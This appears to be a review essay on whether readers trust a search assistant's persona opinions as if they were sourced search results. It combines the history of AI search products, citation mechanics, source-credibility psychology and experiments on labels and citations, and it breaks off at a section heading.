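# Do Users Treat a Chat Persona's Opinions as Search Results?

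## How search and a chat persona came to share one answer

A search assistant is a chat system that answers questions inside a search product or by using live web search. Google's AI Mode is one, and so is ChatGPT when it searches the web. A person types a question in ordinary language and gets a few paragraphs with links. The answer comes from a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate new text. Companies also give the model a persona, which is a consistent character, tone and voice. This persona is usually friendly, confident and quick to recommend.

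Older search engines mostly directed people to other sources of information, and TechTarget describes them as functionally indexes. Someone reading a list of links knows that other people wrote the linked pages. A search assistant's reply, however, can present a fact from a web page and the model's own judgment in the same voice and the same paragraph. Readers might mistake the judgment for something the assistant found. They might also know that it is the model's judgment and still believe it more than they would have elsewhere, because they go to search for information.

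### From answer boxes to assistants

Search engines began answering questions directly well before they could chat. Google's featured snippets put an extract from one web page above the link to that page, so users could see where the words came from. Its knowledge panels gave an automatic summary about a person or an organisation. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Coming to Search Engines. Can You Trust Them?* describes a survey by Aleksandra Urman, a computational social scientist at the University of Zurich, in which almost 80% of respondents considered these features accurate and around 70% considered them objective. The survey was still unpublished when the article appeared in February 2023, but it suggests that people already trusted search engines' direct answers before chat was added.

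Within a week that month, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu each announced that they would put ChatGPT or something like it into their search products. Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose erratic early conversations soon made headlines, was open to the public with a waiting list, while only a small group of testers could use Google's Bard. Perplexity, a start-up founded the previous August, already offered search in conversational English. Urman told Scientific American that people might inherently trust a chatbot that converses with them more than a detached search engine, but she also thought that search engines could lose their reputation as impartial arbiters of truth if they made enough mistakes.

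Adding chat increased Bing's market share by less than one percentage point, according to Fortune (2024). By late 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have reversed their arrangement, with Bing supplying search results to ChatGPT.

Google moved from search towards chat. Its 2023 trial, the Search Generative Experience, became AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries on the results page. AI Mode followed, with its own tab next to Images and Videos and, as PPC Land describes it, room for follow-up questions in the same session. In *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), Google called AI Overviews "a different experience than interacting with an LLM-based chatbot" because they carry out traditional search tasks with the help of its ranking systems. The distinction has since become less clear. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had brought AI Overviews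 and AI Mode together into "one seamless Search experience". By September, Chow (2026) was describing, in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, how much easier Google had made it to move from search results to an AI conversation. A person can now start with an ordinary query and end up talking to an assistant without meaning to.

OpenAI, by contrast, started with a chat persona and added web search to it. It launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024 with a demonstration in which the app listed weekend events in San Francisco from local news sites and then, on a follow-up question, showed a map of restaurants. Fortune (2024) noted that ChatGPT had given some citations before, but that the new feature showed its sources more prominently. In December the company extended search to every logged-in free user. Its product lead, Adam Fry, described the idea to Fortune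 (2024) readers and YouTube viewers as "really just making the ChatGPT experience that you know better".

Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, brought a similar mixture to social networks by answering people on X, and Meta AI did the same on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Grok's share of the app market was growing rapidly, while in about a year ChatGPT's had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% and Google Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%.

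A smaller share has not meant fewer users. *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (EconoTimes, 2026) collects Google's recent statements, and *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) relays OpenAI's.

| Product | Users, by the company's count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | more than 2.5 billion a month | June 2026 | EconoTimes |
| AI Mode | more than 1 billion a month | July 2026 | Pichai |
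| Gemini app (stand-alone chat) | more than 1 billion a month | August 2026 | EconoTimes |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | November 2026 | Schwartz |

These numbers can't be added together, because Google has not disclosed how far its audiences overlap and a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. Still, AI Overviews has clearly grown since the third quarter of 2024, when it had just over 1 billion monthly users, according to Search Engine Journal. The ChatGPT number also includes people who never use it to search. Fry's narrower claim is that ChatGPT's search-like queries now come to roughly a fifth of Google's volume, though OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

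What people ask matters more here than how often they ask. Fry said ChatGPT now searches the web on subjects including people, places, finance and health. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reported Pichai's estimate that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. People have more room to describe their circumstances in a longer question, and asking "which of these should I choose, given that…" invites a recommendation more than typing two keywords does.

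### From question to cited reply

The process has much the same steps at every company, though the details differ. The first step is deciding whether to search. In the version Google offers to outside developers, the model analyses the prompt and determines whether a web search would improve the response. If not, it answers from what it learned in training, and the reply has no sources attached. Two replies in one conversation can therefore look alike even though only one is based on a web search.

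When the model searches, it rarely sends the question as the user typed it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then use the results to write a more specific query about one drug and a conference. It may also use saved details about the user. If someone once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones. Google sometimes sends several related queries at once, which it calls query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

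The next step is retrieval. Google takes pages from its Search index, using the systems that rank ordinary results, and also draws on the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT search relied on outside search providers and on material that partners, including news publishers, supply directly.

The model then writes an answer with the retrieved text as part of its input, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It can also draw on what it absorbed in training, which specialists call its parametric memory because it is stored in the model's numerical parameters. PPC Land describes an answer composed from retrieved material "rather than from parametric memory alone", which implies that memory can still contribute. Because the writing step doesn't require every sentence to come from a page, the model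 can fill a gap from memory, draw a conclusion or add a recommendation, all in the persona's tone.

The citation markers come last. These are the numbers, links or badges that tie part of an answer to a web page. A fairly exact record can sit behind the visible reply. Google's developer system returns the text with a list of segments, each with a start and end position and a pointer to one or more sources. Google's example is a two-sentence reply about the 2024 European football championship. The record links the first sentence, on Spain's victory over England, to Al Jazeera, and the second, on Spain's record number of titles, to both Al Jazeera and UEFA. *GroundingSupport interface*, Google's reference page for programmers, states that the listed sources support the claim made in that particular segment.

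Whoever designs the screen decides how much of this precision reaches the reader. Google requires developers to display the sources and encourages them to link individual statements. But the sample code in Google's guide only lists each web page's title and address, without using the segments. A developer who copied it would display a reply and a set of links without showing which links go with which sentences.

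### A reply about a tram

Suppose a visitor asks a search assistant whether a city's famous tram ride is worth taking. (The city, the tram and the reply are inventions.) The assistant retrieves the operator's fare page and several pages of visitor reviews, and produces this:

> A single ride costs €3.20. Reviewers mostly love the views and complain about the queues. I'd skip it.

One link badge closes the paragraph.

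The fare is a sourced statement because it appears on a page that the system retrieved and cites, where anyone can check it in seconds. The sentence about reviewers is a synthesis, which need not appear on any single page. To produce it, the model combined a batch of reviews, treated some share of them as "mostly", and included some complaints but not others. The reviews can jointly support the result, but a different summary of them might have led with the crowding or the noise. "I'd skip it" is the assistant's opinion, a judgment or recommendation that the model supplies and no retrieved page states. A visitor who loves old trams and doesn't mind waiting could read the same pages and decide to go.

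The word "I" doesn't reliably mark an opinion. If one of the retrieved pages had been a travel column advising people to skip the ride, the third sentence would have repeated that advice in the first person, and its content would have had a source. The model could also have given its opinion without "I", as in "The ride is not worth the fare", which looks like a finding. A sentence is an opinion, in the sense used here, when its content doesn't come from the retrieved pages, and the reader can't tell that from the sentence alone.

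The badge does not help much, because the layout doesn't show which words it covers. A reader used to footnotes may attach it to the words just before it, which are the opinion. Others may take it to cover the whole paragraph, or assume that only prices and dates need sources and connect it with the fare. The badge could even list every page the system opened, including some that had no effect on the text.

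OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This is sensible advice for the fare, which the reader can see at a glance if the badge opens the operator's page. The advice is laborious to follow for "I'd skip it", because confirming that the page doesn't recommend skipping the ride means reading all of it, or all five pages if the badge stands for five.

The system may well hold the missing information. A record like Google's could link the first sentence to the operator, the second to the review pages and the third to no source. A single badge at the end merges these three cases, as does a label on the whole answer. Search Engine Land's *Google Search Generative Experience adds About this result feature* reproduced an early label that described Google's overview as "supported by info from across the web" and from the Knowledge Graph. On the tram reply,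 that label would cover the recommendation as well as the fare.

In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to links in Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* summarised one of them as more links near the text they support. Under that layout, one link badge would follow the fare, another would follow the summary of reviews, and the opinion would have none. This helps readers who infer from the missing badge that the opinion has no linked source, but others will read the opinion the same way as the two sentences before it. Even a nearby link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the text.

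### Misattribution and borrowed authority

Misattribution is the belief that an assistant's opinion came from the retrieved sources. A researcher can test for it directly by showing people the tram reply and asking which sentences they think came from a web page. Someone who credits every sentence to the web will be right about the fare and wrong about the opinion, so the researcher has to ask about both to see that this person isn't telling them apart.

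Borrowed authority is the extra belief in the same words that is due to their appearing in a search setting. It is a difference between two averages:

*borrowed authority for an opinion = mean belief in the opinion shown in search − mean belief in the same words shown in a stand-alone chat*

A researcher could measure belief by asking readers to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that the ride is not worth taking. Reliance is separate because it means acting on an answer, and a tourist may agree and still board the tram. The researcher has to assign people to the search or chat setting at random, because those who choose a search engine may differ from those who choose a chatbot. The answer must also have identical wording in both settings. Comparing ordinary use of AI Overviews and the Gemini app would not work, even though Gemini models power both, because the questions and replies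 would differ along with the setting. If the search version carries a citation badge and the chat version doesn't, the result mixes the effect of the search page with the effect of the badge.

Borrowed authority and misattribution can each occur without the other. One reader may know that "I'd skip it" is the assistant's own view but still give it added weight, assuming that a search company's assistant must be well informed. Another may misattribute the advice to a travel writer but trust it no more as a result, because they don't think highly of travel writers. A clearer badge could correct the second reader's mistake but would not affect the first reader, who already knows the source.

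A result for opinions alone is hard to interpret. Say that agreement with "I'd skip it" averages 50 in a stand-alone chat and 58 in search, so that the borrowed authority is 8 points. People may be lending something extra to the advice, or they may simply give everything on a search page the same small bonus. Measuring the same difference for a fact separates these cases. If belief in the fare also goes up by 8 points, from 70 to 78, readers are applying one bonus to both kinds of sentence and the setting has not led them to distinguish them. If the fare gains 8 points and the opinion gains none, they do distinguish them, and retrieval earns credit only where it could have supplied the content. The quantity to look at is therefore the opinion's gain minus the fact's gain:

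*(opinion in search − opinion in chat) − (fact in search − fact in chat)*

A clearly negative value means that the bonus goes mainly to facts. Zero means that the setting adds equally to both or adds nothing to either. But if belief in the fare already averages 95 in a stand-alone chat, it can't gain more than 5 points, and the opinion may seem to gain more only because it started lower. A less familiar fact, which readers initially doubt about as much as the advice, makes a fairer comparison.

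Some of the extra trust readers give to facts from search is deserved. A live search can find this year's fare, while a model working from memory might give an old one. A reader who trusts the search version more may therefore be showing good trust calibration, the match between how far people trust a system and how far it deserves trust. The case for giving opinions extra trust is weaker, but a reader could reasonably do so because an assistant that has just gone through two hundred reviews may be better placed to advise than one that has read none. In an everyday search, nobody outside the company can tell whether the reviews shaped the advice or the model would have written "I'd skip it" regardless. In an experiment, the researcher can fix the sentence before deciding where each participant will see it, so any difference in belief comes from the setting, which had no part in producing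 the advice.

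## Theories of how a source lends credibility to a message

Long before chat-based search existed, psychologists tested source credibility by keeping a message the same and changing its apparent source. Their experiments give several reasons to expect users to give a persona's opinions the authority of search results, and a few reasons to expect users to discount those opinions. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* that researchers usually distinguish the credibility of the sender, the channel and the message. A search assistant blurs the first two, because its persona seems like a sender but is also part of a search product, which seems like a channel.

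### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication, which the researchers varied while keeping the text the same. Some students read the submarine article as the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the class had rated trustworthy, while others read it as coming from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1.3% had rated trustworthy.

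The students had given their opinions on these subjects five days earlier, in what looked like a general survey. They gave them again right after reading and once more four weeks later. The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings. For each kind of source, Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position and subtracted the percentage after which a student had moved away. This net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap varied a lot by subject, from 36 points for submarines to a slight reversal for cinemas, where a film-gossip columnist did better than Fortune magazine. The results for single subjects are shaky because most of these figures are based on only about 30 readings.

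The source made almost no difference to how many facts the students learned. They answered 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 81.5% after reading distrusted ones. The quiz tested only what students remembered from the articles, so a student could correctly recall a figure from Pravda and still think it was false. The scores therefore don't show that a source's credibility affects only opinions and not belief in facts.

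Every article in the experiment had a named source, so the gap could mean that trusted names raised agreement or that distrusted names lowered it. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation. The measure of borrowed authority is ambiguous in the same way because it compares search with a stand-alone chat. It would be positive even if people distrusted chatbots and a search page merely removed that distrust. A third group that read the opinion with no stated origin would help to show which was happening.

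Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Net agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, to about 12%, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points, to 14%. This delayed rise is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that students learned the content equally well from either source but resisted it when they distrusted the source: "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". In their account, the resistance then faded faster than the content. This could happen even if students still remembered the source's name, as long as it no longer came to mind when they thought about the subject.

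### Losing track of where a belief came from

*Source Monitoring* (1993), by the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, is about forgetting a source altogether. It proposes that memories seldom come with a label giving their origin, so people infer it from what they remember, such as sights and sounds, the time and place, or the effort of having reasoned something through. They are more likely to make mistakes when two sources have left similar memories.

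The tram reply could lead to such mistakes because the fare and "I'd skip it" appear within seconds of each other, in the same typeface and voice. A week later, a visitor who remembers both has little to help tell their sources apart and may misattribute the opinion, reporting that "the reviews said to skip it". The visitor could also make the opposite mistake and credit the assistant with a fare that came from the operator. A memory test should also include sentences that were never in the reply, to detect guessing.

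Depending on the group, between 86% and 93% of the Yale students could name an article's source right after reading, but only 55% to 77% could after four weeks. Memory was worst among students who distrusted the source and hadn't shared its position beforehand, which is the group where a sleeper effect would appear. That group was too small for Hovland and Weiss to establish whether the students who forgot the source were also the ones who changed their minds.

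In *Who Taught Me That?*, Vraga and colleagues (2011) studied blog posts that break up a mainstream news article with the blogger's commentary, a format closer to the search reply. A blogger and a reporter usually write differently, which gives readers a cue for remembering who wrote what. A search assistant rewrites web pages in its own voice, so source monitoring predicts that readers will confuse sources more often there than on the blog.

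### Which source gets the credit

Each article in the Yale booklet had one name under it, but the tram reply has several sources, and a reader could credit the reviewers, the sites that published them, the model or the search company.

Readers can treat whoever selected a text as its source. *Conceptualizing sources in online news* (Sundar and Nass, 2001) reports an experiment in which 48 people read the same six stories on an online news service. The researchers told each group that a different selector had chosen the stories, either news editors, the computer terminal, other users or the participants themselves. Perceptions of the stories differed significantly depending on the supposed selector. Each group had only about twelve people, so the experiment is better evidence that the supposed selector affects perceptions than of how large the effect is.

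Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, concluded that people treat the computer itself as a source and don't simply look past it to its programmers. They gave everyone an identical session at a computer but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, though the instruction should have made no difference if people always had the programmer in mind. A second study, which replaced the programmer with a person on a network, also found a difference. By Sundar and Nass's reasoning, users would respond to a persona as a speaker in its own right and not as a spokesman for Google or OpenAI.

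When a message comes through several sources, less involved readers are often influenced most by the one that delivers it. Kang and colleagues (2011), in *Source cues in online news*, varied the credibility of the source that delivered a news story and of a more distant source behind it. Among their 231 participants, highly involved readers considered both sources, while less involved readers mostly went by the one that delivered the story. If the same holds for chat, someone idly checking a tram time would judge a reply mostly by the assistant that gave it, while someone planning an expensive trip would also look at the cited sites.

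*Who Posted That Story?* describes an experiment with 233 people that tested Facebook posts in which a friend shared a news story from a media organisation. Cues about the organisation directly affected how credible people found the story, but cues about the friend did not, even though the friend was the nearer source. Perhaps readers disregard a nearby source when they don't hold it responsible for the content. If so, users might also disregard a chat persona that seems only to relay web content, and judge its opinions by the credibility of the pages behind them.

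### Specialist televisions and trusted links

In an experiment published in 1996, Nass, Reeves and Leshner showed everyone the same news and entertainment segments but varied the labels on the televisions. Some people watched everything on a "news and entertainment television", while others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". According to a review of *The Media Equation*, people with the specialist sets rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable. Stanford University News Service attributed the result to a social norm of thinking less of generalists.

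This is the older experiment closest to borrowed authority, because a television set has no influence on whether a news report is objective. But it compared specialists with a generalist, and a search engine is partly both. A search engine specialises in finding information, which should make a stated fare more credible. It has no special standing on whether a tram is worth riding, since it answers questions about everything.

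Shopping experiments suggest that a specialist adviser can also raise trust in the website and content around it. In Koh and Sundar (2010), *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media*, 140 people shopped for wine online with an automated agent. Those with a specialist agent put more trust in the agent, the website and the product descriptions. Koh and Sundar's *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* (2010) describes a second wine experiment, in which 124 people used an agent, a website and a computer, each presented as either a specialist or a generalist. All three affected trust and how long people took to decide, and the effect of each depended on the others. An assistant presented as a travel expert might therefore make "I'd skip it" more persuasive than a general assistant would, and also lend some credibility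 to the fare.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) explained such results by arguing that people automatically respond to media as they do to real people and places, citing 35 studies. In one, people rated a computer's performance more highly when that computer asked them about it than when a different computer did, as if they were being polite. The participants were not aware of this, and Reeves and Nass concluded that interviews and surveys can't settle whether it happens. Someone who sincerely says a search page has no effect on them may be wrong. Politeness could also distort a study of search assistants if the assistant itself asks people how much they trusted its answer.

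Trust transfer occurs when people base their initial trust in an unfamiliar person or organisation on a connection with a familiar one. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, found that a link between two websites made people see the organisations behind them as more similar and more likely to have a business relationship. Those perceptions raised trust in the linked site.

Stewart and Zhang (2002) explain the method in a follow-up on the effects of the nature and direction of hypertext links. The follow-up appeared before the paper it builds on. People shopping for a laptop visited the sites of a computing magazine they tended to trust and a vendor they had never heard of. In a pretest with 114 people, those who saw a link thought the two companies were more closely related, and the stronger they thought the relationship was, the more they trusted the vendor. Seeing the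 companies as similar had no such effect. People who trusted the vendor more also had a greater intention to buy.

The direction of the link matters for a search assistant. An assistant inside a search engine is like the vendor, because the trusted company introduces it. A citation badge links the other way, from the assistant to a site the reader may know better. Stewart and Zhang had two competing hypotheses about such links. One was that trust passes to the unfamiliar party whichever way the link points. The other was that people form a cautious first impression of the unfamiliar party and extend it to the familiar one, so an odd recommendation would make a reader doubt the tram operator's page. The badge lends authority to the assistant's opinion only if the first hypothesis is right.

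### Machines as objective, and as poor judges

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, explained credibility through heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use when they don't examine a message closely. One of these, the machine heuristic, is the assumption that machines are objective and free of human bias. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic*, says it has become one of the most frequently used theories in research on automated journalism. The heuristic is a belief about what machines are like, whereas automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself.

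*Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) reports an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine or a human agent. They were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. Penn State quoted Sundar as saying that the kind of agent made no difference to people who didn't believe in the machine heuristic. The effect therefore depends on what a person already thinks of machines, and an average over all users could obscure a large difference between two groups.

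Handing over a card number also differs from taking advice. One possible reason for the result is that people expect a machine to keep the number private, which doesn't require trusting it to judge a tram ride. Some people hold a negative version of the heuristic, that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgments. Someone can believe both versions and trust a machine to find the fare but not to assess the scenery. For that person, the search setting would increase belief in the fact but have little or no effect on belief in the opinion. An "AI" label could similarly lower belief in a recommendation by reminding readers that it doesn't come from anyone with experience of trams.

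A persona may weaken the machine heuristic. A results page with no narrator seems more mechanical than an assistant that says "I" and makes jokes. If people believe search engines because they seem impersonal, they would be less likely to believe one with a persona.

### A speaker one can doubt

A noticeable character also reminds readers that someone or something is speaking, so they can ask whether to believe it. The army film research that preceded the Yale experiment offers some support for this. A film changed opinions less among soldiers who thought it was meant as propaganda than among those who thought it was meant to inform. Hovland and Weiss cautioned that the suspicious soldiers might have been harder to persuade of anything.

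People can notice a speaker without doubting it, and the speaker's manner affects whether they trust it. Stanford University News Service reported that people disliked and distrusted a computer tutor that praised itself in its own voice. Users may notice a modest, friendly persona and like it, in which case its character would make its opinion more credible.

In Penn State's *In ChatGPT we trust?*, Sundar and the graduate student Yongnam Jung discuss interviews in which participants enjoyed having a human-like conversation with ChatGPT, which Jung said increased their trust. But participants were sceptical of its results because, at the time, it didn't give references as Google and Wikipedia did. The study was very small, and most participants were in higher education. Still, if the lack of references caused the scepticism, a search assistant that gives references removes that cause for the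 whole reply, including any sentence the references don't support.

### Predictions for an opinion inside search

Most of these theories concern first impressions. Only source credibility and source monitoring cover what happens later in much detail, but their predictions can be combined with those of the other theories.

| Account | Right after reading | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | The opinion gains if people trust search more than chat | The gain shrinks |
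| Source layering | Casual readers judge the opinion by the assistant, involved readers also by the cited pages | No separate prediction |
| Specialist labels | The fact gains; the opinion gains if the assistant seems expert in the subject | No separate prediction |
| Trust transfer | The opinion gains if the assistant seems closely connected to a trusted company or site | No separate prediction |
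| Machine heuristic | The fact gains; the opinion gains or loses depending on what the reader thinks of machines | No separate prediction |
| Source monitoring | Few errors while the reply is still on screen | More people credit the opinion to web pages |
| Discounted speaker | The opinion loses where the persona is noticeable | Belief recovers as the persona stops coming to mind |

Measuring belief only once, right after reading, can't distinguish all of these theories. Suppose again that agreement with "I'd skip it" averages 58 in search and 50 in a stand-alone chat. If trust in the setting caused the gap, the two averages should converge over the following month. If readers had been discounting a conspicuous persona, agreement should rise, perhaps in both settings. Source monitoring could also produce a rise, once people start to remember the advice as coming from a travel writer, so the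 researcher also has to ask them where they think it came from.

In the delayed test, a researcher should ask whether the tram is worth riding before mentioning any assistant, because Hovland and Weiss expected the sleeper effect to disappear if an experimenter reminded people of the source while asking for their opinion. Hovland and Weiss also suggested testing each person only once after the reading, since an early answer could influence a later one.

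The results of even a well-run delayed test might not apply to regular users. The Yale students read each article once, with the name at the end, and then had little reason to think about the author. Hovland and Weiss did not expect a sleeper effect when people associate a communicator with a position so closely that thinking of the subject brings the communicator to mind. Someone who asks the same assistant for travel advice every day may keep remembering whose advice it was, so the persona could make the advice more or less persuasive for much longer than four weeks.

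## Experiments that change the label or interface and keep the words

Since 2023, several teams have shown people the same words under different labels or in different layouts. Some compared AI search with ordinary search, and others compared a chat window with an encyclopedia page or a news article. Most used informational text, so their results apply more directly to facts, like the fare in the tram reply, than to opinions, like "I'd skip it".

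### One Google answer, two labels

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,927 American adults. In January 2024, Li and Aral put nine questions to Google's AI search, then still a trial, and saved the answers. Five questions were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four covered government policy on inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harms of climate change.

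That spring the researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups, who all read the same nine answers. One group was told that AI had written them. Another saw them in a box like Google's featured snippets and was falsely told that AI had not written them. Neither group saw any links. The other four groups saw the answers labelled as AI, with additions such as links or coloured highlighting.

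After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked participants how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the main differences in points.

| Change to the answer | Trust | Willingness to share | Distinguishable from chance? |
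|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional search label and box instead of AI label | +0.043 | +0.141 | Sharing only |
| Links added | +0.091 | +0.121 | Both |
| Explanation of AI search added | −0.011 | +0.011 | Neither |
| Coloured highlighting added | −0.157 | −0.179 | Both |
| One bad link instead of all good links | −0.021 | −0.008 | Neither |
| Orange highlighting only, instead of orange and green | −0.338 | −0.490 | Both |
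| Mostly negative user feedback instead of mostly positive | −0.213 | −0.286 | Both |

Readers trusted the same text 0.043 points more when it was labeled traditional search than when it was labeled AI search. The difference would be about that size if one reader in 23 had scored every answer a full point higher. Li and Aral have only weak evidence for their conclusion that people trust AI search less. Their main analysis treats 44,343 ratings as independent even though each person gave nine, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. When they randomly reshuffled people between the groups 500 times, about 27% of the shuffles produced a trust difference at least as large as the real one, compared with 2.4% for the difference in sharing. The AI label probably made people slightly less willing to share an answer. If it also changed how much they trusted the answer, the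 change was too small to detect reliably, even with this many participants.

Both versions looked like part of Google, so the experiment measures how much trust an answer within search loses when it has an AI label and a different answer box. Without a stand-alone chat for comparison, it doesn't measure how much authority an answer gains from appearing in Google. The traditional version also lacked the link that normally accompanies a featured snippet, so users may have trusted it less than they would on an actual results page.

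Before seeing any answers, the explanation group read a text adapted from Google's description of its AI search. The text described how high-quality web results support the output and reduce errors, and it listed some limitations. On average, reading it made no difference to trust, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more afterward. Telling people that search results support an answer may therefore matter mostly to newcomers, or the promises and warnings may have cancelled out for everyone else.

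College graduates, people who had worked in technology, frequent users of AI and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than other participants did. Links raised trust most among people without a college degree, people who hadn't worked in technology and Democrats. Li and Aral also describe people with less experience of AI as more susceptible to links, but they found that the effect of links didn't differ significantly by how often people used AI. The experiment didn't assign how often participants used AI, so its results don't show whether using AI search builds trust or trusting it leads people to use it.

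About a third of the participants had never used an AI search engine, but AI search has since become much more familiar. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. If familiarity builds trust, the small penalty for the AI label may have shrunk or disappeared since the experiment.

### Links that few readers test

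AI answers with links scored 0.091 points higher on trust than AI answers without them. This is about twice the advantage of the traditional search version, so a cited AI answer did at least as well as an uncited answer presented as coming from ordinary search. Because most search assistants now show links, the cited version better represents current products.

Li and Aral also tested whether the quality of the links affected trust. In five of the answers, they replaced one link with a broken or invalid link, and in two more they replaced one with a working link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the links group saw some answers with a bad link and some without. Trust was only 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two remaining answers were unsuitable for this test because they already contained mistakes by Google. Its answer on fighting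 inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation.

These readers paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer on each question than people who saw AI answers without links, and clicked slightly more. Even so, Li and Aral found no sign that the readers noticed a bad link, including on the first question, where they took the most time. Most of the altered answers still had good links, so the experiment shows that one bad link can go unnoticed, but does not show how people would react if every link were bad.

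Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave some participants citations that had nothing to do with the answer. In March 2024, their 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own into a simple website, and ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer. Each citation was a number that displayed a web address when they held the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others saw addresses from the answers to earlier participants' questions.

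ChatGPT had not used any of these pages, because the search came after it had written the answer, so even the relevant citations were not strictly sources. The experiment tests how people respond to citation markers on an answer that came entirely from the model. An assistant's opinion beside a link badge also comes entirely from the model.

Trust averaged 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.394 points and that making them random subtracted 0.268, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but this difference is small enough to be chance, and their regression doesn't test it separately.

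The loss from random citations is hard to explain. Relevant and random citations looked the same unless someone hovered over a number, and people checked only 193 of 1,976 cited answers. If noticing the wrong addresses caused the whole loss, those few answers would have had to lose nearly three points each. But when people checked random citations, the average trust rating was 7.55, far too high for that explanation. Some of the loss may instead come from chance differences between the 87 people who received random citations and the 110 who received relevant ones. In that case, the benefit of an unchecked citation is probably larger than 0.13 points and doesn't depend on whether the page is relevant.

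Checking was correlated with lower trust but may not have caused it, because people chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. People who checked a random citation didn't trust the next answers any less, which suggests that the discovery didn't lower their trust in the system.

Studies of search assistants have found similar results. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which answers users preferred from language models with web search. Citations that supported a claim were associated with greater preference (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in the Edge browser. Citations made participants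 trust answers more but didn't make them feel a need to check them. When participants did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot.

Citations can sometimes help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made correct claims about a dataset seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. Each citation linked a claim to the analysis behind it, and readers may have found it easier to compare the two than to search a web page for a matching sentence.

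These studies show that a marker can make a whole answer more credible. They didn't measure which sentences readers thought a citation covered, so they can't show whether this happens because readers misattribute sentences to the cited source.

### Orange and green sentences

Highlighting shows readers which statements have support, so it might limit how much credibility an opinion gains from nearby citations. In Li and Aral's experiment, green highlighting marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked claims that conflicted with evidence online. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours, and others had only orange.

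Across both versions, highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points. Li and Aral say that each version reduced trust, but their figures suggest that the orange-only version accounted for nearly all of the drop, since it scored 0.338 points below the version with both colours. If each version appeared on about half the answers, trust fell by about a third of a point with orange alone and barely changed with both colours.

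Marking weak claims may not reduce trust in the whole answer if the display also marks well-supported ones. But participants rated whole answers, so nobody knows whether they believed the orange sentences less than the green ones or whether the green made up for the orange. Opinions would also fit awkwardly into this scheme. "I'd skip it" might get an orange mark because no page says the same thing, even though the assistant has made no factual error.

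### Chat windows and encyclopedia pages

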